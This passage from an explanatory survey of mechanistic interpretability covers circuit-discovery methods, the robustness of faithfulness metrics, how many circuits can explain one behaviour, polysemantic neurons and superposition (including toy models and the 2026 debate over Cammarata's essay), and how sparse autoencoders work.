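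Suppose the divergence is 0.020 and $\tau$ is 0.003. ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.021, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence to 0.030. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so a thousand increases of 0.001 could add up to a large error. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tries the edges.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. In one task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the circuit found by hand, and these covered all five of its component types. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and the measure of performance.

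ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, need only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how small changes in activations would affect the output. For one activation $x$ and a performance measure $L$, the estimate is

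$$(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupted}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

On average, this recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, including ACDC. However, the estimate assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Suppose a later component passes on $x$ only up to a maximum of 1, and $x$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the component's output from 1 to 0. But a small change at $x = 3$ has no effect, so the slope there is zero and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0.

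A variant with integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*). In the example, the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is correct. Seth and colleagues make this variant the default in their software, which offers thirteen search algorithms.

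### Comparing search methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for such methods, with four tasks ranging from indirect object identification to school science questions. It fixes the corrupted version of every prompt and keeps some test examples private. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, it defines faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

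where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If these are 2.5 for the circuit, 3.5 for the model and −0.5 with everything replaced, then $f$ is 3/4, or 75%.

Researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, so the benchmark has two scores, both calculated over ten circuit sizes. One is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The other measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction. Leaving out heads that lower the correct answer's logit, such as the negative name movers, could raise $f$ to 120%, which would improve the first score and worsen the second. Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were attribution methods and those that learn through training which components to keep.

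All these methods start again for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trains a single policy (a network that chooses actions) to prune circuits in GPT-2 small. Attribution scores first reduce the graph to 3,000 edges. At each step, the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all remaining edges out of one component, or stops. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and drops sharply if faithfulness falls below a target.

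Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, all variants of three tasks, and tested it on seven new ones. Without further training, its circuits for the new behaviours contained most or all of the components named in earlier studies, where such studies existed. A short period of extra training on each behaviour improved the circuits. A policy trained from scratch on one behaviour for more than twice as long still kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges, so the first policy had learned something general about pruning from its original training.

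The policy is not yet a better way to find circuits. The table compares its circuits after the extra training with ACDC's, all with a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

| New behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: model runs | Policy: edges | Policy: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 700 | 2,551 |

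The policy's figures leave out the runs used for training, about 600,000 originally and 40,000 more for each behaviour. Khadka claims only that a model can learn to find circuits, not that this reduces the total number of runs. Khadka also had to exclude induction, because a faithful circuit for it required a pool of about 16,000 edges, half of the whole graph. Although induction is one of the best understood behaviours, it doesn't have a small circuit in GPT-2 small at this level of detail.

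### Scores that change with the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the 87% score for the indirect object circuit depends on the test. Among other things, they varied whether they replaced whole heads or single edges, whether the replacement values were averages or came from another prompt, and whether they replaced outputs at every token or only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. Depending on these choices, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. The median score was well over 100% when they replaced edges at specific positions, the method that matches the original hypothesis most closely.

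A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before scoring or score each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, with an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which can hide errors in opposite directions. Their circuit matches the model on average, but Miller and colleagues found that its scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

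They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only position information, which is the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another prompt, because nothing changes, but essential when its value is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested found it perfectly.

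Scores can therefore disagree and still be meaningful. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to suit the question. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while mean ablation takes that decision as given and tests only the choice of name. This approach works well when researchers state the question in advance, but a figure like 87% has no clear meaning without a description of the test. Fixed benchmarks make scores comparable, but only by having everyone test the same version of the question.

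### Several circuits for one behaviour

A more basic objection is that many circuits may pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid explanations, where an explanation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations.

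The researchers got a similar result working in the other direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger but also do far more tasks, so it's unclear which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to larger models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them should show why.

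They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control a model. This is reasonable if the goal is to edit a behaviour, but it doesn't help researchers find out which algorithm the network uses, which was the original aim of circuits research.

In language models, a circuit search can give different results on different samples of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that importance scores vary from prompt to prompt and that researchers average them over a limited sample. Applying a cutoff to these averages can then turn small differences in score into different circuits. With a cutoff of 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on another appears in only one of the two circuits. The paper allows that the circuits may still share a stable "functional core".

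Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a core of edges shared across circuits. They ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules and confirmed that the tests could tell the rules apart. They concluded that ACDC had found interchangeable versions of one mechanism, and suggested running a search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

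A competition based on MIB supports this advice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many published scores may be too high. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even if the search selected only one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

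The reply doesn't cover every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that researchers make, including the ablation, the measure and the size of the circuit. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But their functional agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they did not behave like versions of one mechanism. That study used one model and one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and mainly varied the tokens. Repeating one search may therefore give equivalent circuits even if changing the method does not. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the strongest form of the problem as two faithful circuits with little overlap, and this problem would remain even if every search were perfectly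 repeatable.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also asked whether a model uses the same components for different examples of a task, and whether it uses different components for different tasks. They studied six tasks in five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, and they defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

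| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but barely specific to their tasks. For example, removing the circuit for addition also removes much of what the model needs for unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly from one example to the next.

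A different attribution method gave the same overall contrast but selected different components. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the share of all selected components that appear in both circuits. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Differences between these circuits could therefore reflect the search method more than the tasks.

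Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap need not be a failure of the method. A model may reuse general operations in many tasks, as it does with induction, and this may be why it can handle new situations. The shared components would then be worth studying in their own right, but a component that every task needs still doesn't explain how the model does addition in particular. Addition was the one exception at the level of heads and MLP layers. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, so some circuits of this kind do contain task-specific parts.

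### Circuits that depend on the dataset

A search returns one circuit for whatever examples it receives, even if the model handles them in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by mixing two tasks that rely on different circuits, one adding numbers and the other remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about the same as or higher than the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. Only 28% of its edges belonged to both separate circuits, and nearly all the rest belonged to one or the other, which shows that the search had joined two mechanisms. This could not be detected from the high faithfulness scores.

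The same thing can happen within one task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two or three people. Each circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. On Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The results differed between tasks. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions in all nine comparisons, so some mechanisms cover a whole task. Wang and colleagues had defended narrow studies by comparing them to biologists' work on model organisms, where detailed knowledge of one species helps researchers understand others. The comparison justifies studying 15 sentence templates closely, but it doesn't justify assuming that the circuit handles other sentences of the same kind.

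*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping the examples before searching for circuits. The method calculates attribution scores for each example, groups examples with similar scores, and finds a separate circuit for each group. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking whether each group's circuit works on the other groups.

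## Neurons with several meanings and superposition

Researchers could read the curve circuit from its weights because they knew what its neurons detected, but many other neurons in InceptionV1 seem to respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called these neurons polysemantic and considered them a major challenge for circuits research.

### One neuron for cats and cars

Olah and colleagues give the example of neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the simplest explanation, that all three share some visual property, because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element.

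A neuron is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things, and whether things are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. InceptionV1's neuron for dog heads facing either way responds to two quite different sets of images, but it is not polysemantic because both sets show the same kind of object.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Suppose a weight of 2 connects two neurons. If the earlier neuron detects only wheels and the later one only cars, the weight means that wheels count as evidence for a car. If each neuron has five meanings, the same weight connects 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. Perhaps one pair is useful to the network and the other 24 are side effects that other weights have to cancel, but the weight alone doesn't show which pair is useful. Following the path to a third neuron with five meanings gives 125 combinations.

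Olah and colleagues hoped either to train networks without polysemantic neurons or to "unfold" existing networks into larger ones in which each neuron has a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders later became the main tool for unfolding.

### A car detector that spreads into dog neurons

One circuit seemed to show why polysemantic neurons form. The InceptionV1 neuron in layer mixed4c that responds to windows above wheels appears to detect only cars. Olah and colleagues reported that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, instead of giving cars their own neuron again.

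The network had a clean car detector and then mixed its output with something else, so the polysemantic neurons are not simply a failure to separate cars from dogs. Zoom In calls this superposition and suggests that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can determine which is present, so the network doesn't need to reserve a neuron for cars.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a car raises each of three dog neurons by 0.5, and a dog of one breed raises only one of them, by 1. A later neuron receives input from each with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1. A car gives it 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and a dog gives it 1 − 1 = 0, so it responds only to the car. A photograph of a dog beside a car gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, three times the correct value, but such photographs are rare.

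The explanation also relies on geometry. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$.

### A network with known features

This explanation is hard to check in InceptionV1 because nobody has a complete list of the features the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

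The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent ($x_i = 0$) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one with $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the original:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The entry of $W^T W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $W_i \cdot W_j$, the overlap between two directions. This is how much feature $j$ adds to the reading of feature $i$. The overlap is zero if the directions are perpendicular, and otherwise the features interfere with each other.

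Training minimizes the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets the cost of an error on feature $i$.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With $W = (1, 0)$, the network keeps the first feature and drops the second. With $W = (1, -1)$, it stores both in opposite directions, and the totals before ReLU are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the totals are 1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into the correct answer, 1 and 0. If both features have a value of 1, both totals are 0, and the network loses both features.

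A simplified calculation shows when sharing the dimension is worthwhile. Suppose there is no bias, each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is present with probability $p$. The first has an importance of 1 and the second an importance of $I$, which is at most 1. Dropping the second feature costs $Ip$ on average. Storing both causes errors only when both are present, which costs $(1 + I)p^2$. Sharing is therefore better when

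$$p < \frac{I}{1 + I}.$$

If the features are equally important, they should share the dimension whenever each is present less than half the time. If the second is a tenth as important, the limit falls to about 9%. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in trained networks, they found sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

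Without the ReLU, the −1 in the example would remain as an error. A purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest.

### Five features in two dimensions

When a network has only two dimensions for five features and the features are usually present, it represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. But when Elhage and colleagues made the features equally important and had each appear only 5% of the time, the network represented the five features as directions forming a regular pentagon.

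Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. For arrows of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, so it is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the others. The table shows what the network outputs without a bias when the features that are present have a value of 1:

| Features present | Totals before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
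| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the negative interference without introducing any error. The two readings of 0.31 remain, but the network can reduce them with a negative bias and lengthen the arrows to keep the correct reading high. For instance, if it lengthened the arrows so that every overlap grew by 45% and set the bias to −0.45, the readings would be 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. However, a feature with a value of 0.3 would then also be read as 0, since 0.3 × 1.45 is less than 0.45.

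The last row shows the worst case. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow that points towards feature 2, so feature 2 gets the strongest reading even though it is absent. No choice of bias fixes this, because a weaker feature 2 on its own would produce the same stored vector.

Sparsity determines how often such collisions happen. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only 2.3% contain more than one. If each is present half the time, 16% of inputs contain exactly one and 81% contain more. The same network therefore uses the pentagon when features are sparse and drops three of the five when they are common.

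Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, as one would expect when five features share two dimensions equally. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which correspond to opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

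### From directions to neurons

The compressed list $h$ has no natural axes, much like the residual stream, so these networks have no neurons in the middle that could be polysemantic. To create neurons there, Elhage and colleagues applied a second ReLU to $h$. With ten features and five neurons, the features then lined up with the neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, neurons began to represent several, and the same network could contain both kinds of neuron.

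"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether neurons can compute with features in superposition. The task was to output the absolute value of every feature, which normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. At that rate, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features, but networks with 40 neurons and 100 sparse features computed approximate answers for more than 20. Many of their neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture.

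These experiments show that networks can learn superposition and identify conditions that favour it. They can't establish that InceptionV1 or a language model uses superposition, because the researchers chose the features and how often they appeared. The researchers called it "very unclear" what would generalize to real networks.

### An observation and one possible cause

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A network can have polysemantic neurons even if it has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents cars as (1, 1) and dogs as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but the two directions are perpendicular, so a later neuron can recover either feature without interference. Researchers could separate these features by rotating the axes.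 That wouldn't work in a case of superposition, such as five features in two dimensions, because no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

A neuron may also look polysemantic because its one meaning is unfamiliar. If a neuron tracked the entropy of a gas, someone who had never heard of entropy would see it respond when the gas got warmer and when two gases mixed, and might list these as unrelated meanings.

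Superposition doesn't require polysemantic neurons, since it can occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Evidence that neurons have single meanings therefore doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Finding that a neuron activates for unrelated things doesn't prove superposition either.

### A co-author withdraws the example

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, found the car circuit with Olah in 2019 but rejected the original explanation of it in October 2026. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that the main early examples of superposition were misreadings. The car circuit was the only example Cammarata and Olah showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

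The objection is that "nothing reads that combination". If superposition stored the car feature for later use, some later neurons should detect the car's pattern across the dog neurons, as in the invented example above. Cammarata says there are none, attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

This undermines the car circuit as evidence, because a pattern that no later layer uses isn't working as storage. But showing that nothing uses a pattern is harder than finding one neuron that does, since several neurons could each use part of it. The retraction also concerns one circuit in one image network and doesn't affect the toy model's mathematics. It does remove the best-known case in which researchers thought they had seen superposition in the weights of a real network.

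According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. This contradicts *Zoom In*, which explicitly ruled out a shared feature. A V shape could link a cat's face to the front of a car, though its connection to cat legs is less obvious. The methods used on the curve detectors could settle the question. If the new reading is right, the neuron should respond to drawings of a V that contain neither animal nor car, and it should respond less to photographs of cats and cars with the V removed.

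### Retrained image networks

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained network. The essay attributes the original result to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and to weak interpretability tools that made those layers seem harder to interpret than they were.

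A better architecture of the same size removed nearly all the mixing of unrelated features. This is the essay's strongest evidence against superposition as the cause of the mixing in InceptionV1. A shortage of neurons alone can't explain the difference between two networks of the same size, though the new architecture may learn different features or use its space more efficiently.

Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and reports that all were broadly interpretable. A neuron that responds to many kinds of car in the smaller versions splits into neurons for particular cars in the larger ones. The toy model would not have predicted this, because its features don't resemble one another. In photographs, a jeep and a sports car share wheels, windows and a general shape, so a network with too few neurons can merge them with little loss.

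The closest result in the toy model concerns features that always appear together. When Elhage and colleagues gave the network too little room for both features, it sometimes stored their average instead of using superposition, and it did this more often as the features became less sparse. Both outcomes are therefore possible in principle, and much of the dispute is about which conditions hold in real networks.

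Language models may face different conditions from image networks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a language model benefits from knowing about people and events that come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. Elhage and colleagues gave this extreme sparsity as a reason to expect superposition in language models in particular, so an image classifier with little superposition is weak evidence that language models also have little.

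### Counting the meanings of neurons in language models

For language models, Cammarata relies on "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters reportedly gave similar results.

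Earlier figures were far lower. By Cammarata's account, a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that same year, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions have changed since then, so the gap doesn't measure how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become.

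Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds positively to poetry and negatively to dice would count as two clean poles, but a researcher reading its weights would still have to track both meanings. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 90% clean poles would mean that 81% of neurons had two clean poles.

The figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata acknowledges this and says that weak activations mostly add related things. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. But the toy networks that computed absolute values also contained neurons with clean strong activations and mixed weak ones. If we counted only strong activations, we would classify those neurons as clean even though the networks used superposition. The better test is whether the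 weak activations are unrelated to the strong ones and whether they affect what the model does.

A list of the texts that activate a neuron can overstate how many meanings it has, because the neuron may have the same effect on the output in texts that seem unrelated. Cammarata found that apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron often came just before the word "boat". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

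Another comparison is less favourable to superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. These models can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, so there is less need for features to share them. But Cammarata reports that mixture-of-experts models and ordinary ones look roughly similar. If mixed meanings came mainly from features sharing neurons to save space, there might have been a visible difference, though a rough audit could miss a small one.

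### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its meaning in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step followed naturally from the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined two arbitrary patterns.

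Superposition would instead group features that almost never appear together. In the toy model, networks tend to let such features interfere, and being similar gives features no advantage. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about a neuron's history. Under recursive generalization, an intermediate meaning should connect each new meaning to an old one, whereas superposition could add an unrelated meaning without any such link.

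Researchers can test this on copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and Cammarata reports that the pattern holds wherever neurons' growth has been visible. But almost any two meanings can be linked by a long enough chain once both are known. Stronger evidence would be predicting a neuron's next offshoot before it appears, or showing that people can tell real chains from chains between randomly paired meanings without being told which are which.

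Even if recursive generalization correctly explains why a neuron has three related meanings, researchers still have to distinguish three sets of inputs. Knowing how the meanings are related makes the neuron easier to describe, but a single weight between two such neurons still applies to several pairs of meanings.

### What the critics dispute

The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. That is a reasonable description of the broadest claims about language models, which rested on preliminary audits when Potts commented, but it is less fair to the retrained image network, which other researchers can browse and check. Goodfire has since released more systematic evidence on language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges,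 Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is compatible with the 90% figure because the two measure different things. A label such as "responds to the *Titanic*" describes what a neuron responds to, but doesn't explain how the neuron's inputs produce that response or how millions of neurons together produce an answer. Researchers could label 90% of the neurons and still understand very little of the computation, much as someone can know the names of a program's variables without knowing what the program does.

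Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. If the essay is right, it matters a great deal to someone who believed that polysemantic neurons made circuits unreadable, but less to someone who thinks the number of neurons and their interactions is the harder problem. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

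*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that disputes the conclusion on different grounds, found that larger models need more neurons for each token. This doesn't show how many meanings each neuron has, and a test of the 90% figure is still to come.

### Superposition in the residual stream but not in neurons

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that a typical well-trained transformer compresses features by something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers only models at or close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

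Two of the four reasons concern noise. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The toy networks that computed absolute values show that neurons can compute in superposition, but they had only one hidden layer, so their errors could not carry into further layers. They don't show whether a model with dozens of layers could tolerate the same interference at every step.

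Another reason is that the stream needs much more compression. A 50-layer model typically has about 200 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream, so even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, the stream would not have enough perpendicular directions for all of them. Superposition can therefore occur in the stream without occurring in the neurons, so finding neurons with a single meaning is not evidence against it.

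The remaining reason is that the weight-splitting method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons held many features in superposition, we would expect more parts than neurons. This evidence is more direct than an argument about drawbacks, but it depends on the method finding all the parts, including those that rarely matter, which are the most likely to be in superposition.

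If Linsefors is right, circuits research has one fewer obstacle, but interference weights remain a problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats neurons as polysemantic, but points out that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the narrow stream. Suppose one neuron writes along an arrow of the pentagon and a later neuron reads along the next arrow. Their virtual weight is 0.31, although the two neurons may be unrelated. The researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, that went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. A researcher who knew the meaning of every neuron could still mistake such a weight for part of a circuit.

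## Circuits built from learned features

"Zoom In" proposed unfolding polysemantic neurons, and researchers try to do this one layer at a time with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder learns a set of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers can then use these learned features, instead of neurons or attention heads, as the nodes of a circuit.

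### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes an activation for each learned feature:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$:

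$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer of two neurons outputs (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first direction plus four times the second gives (3, 4), and so does five times the third. The activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the third feature is used alone. All directions have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

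The penalty also makes activations slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and an activation of 5 would reconstruct the input exactly. The loss is 5 at that value but 0.5² + 4.5 = 4.75 at an activation of 4.5, so training favors the smaller value.

### From 512 neurons to a production model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They had first tried to train models without polysemantic neurons. In some of these models, only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

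To see why, suppose four contexts are equally common, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the neuron with two meanings gives better predictions.

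Bricken and colleagues therefore decomposed the activations of a model that was already trained. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in most detail. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying only neurons would have missed the feature.

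The researchers used path expansion from the 2021 framework to see how the feature affects the output. They multiplied the feature's direction by the MLP layer's output weights and the unembedding. The feature raises the logits of Arabic characters, and removing it made the model worse at predicting them. The autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature.

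One of the researchers also scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. When the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. An autoencoder with 131,072 features and a weaker penalty kept 94.5%.

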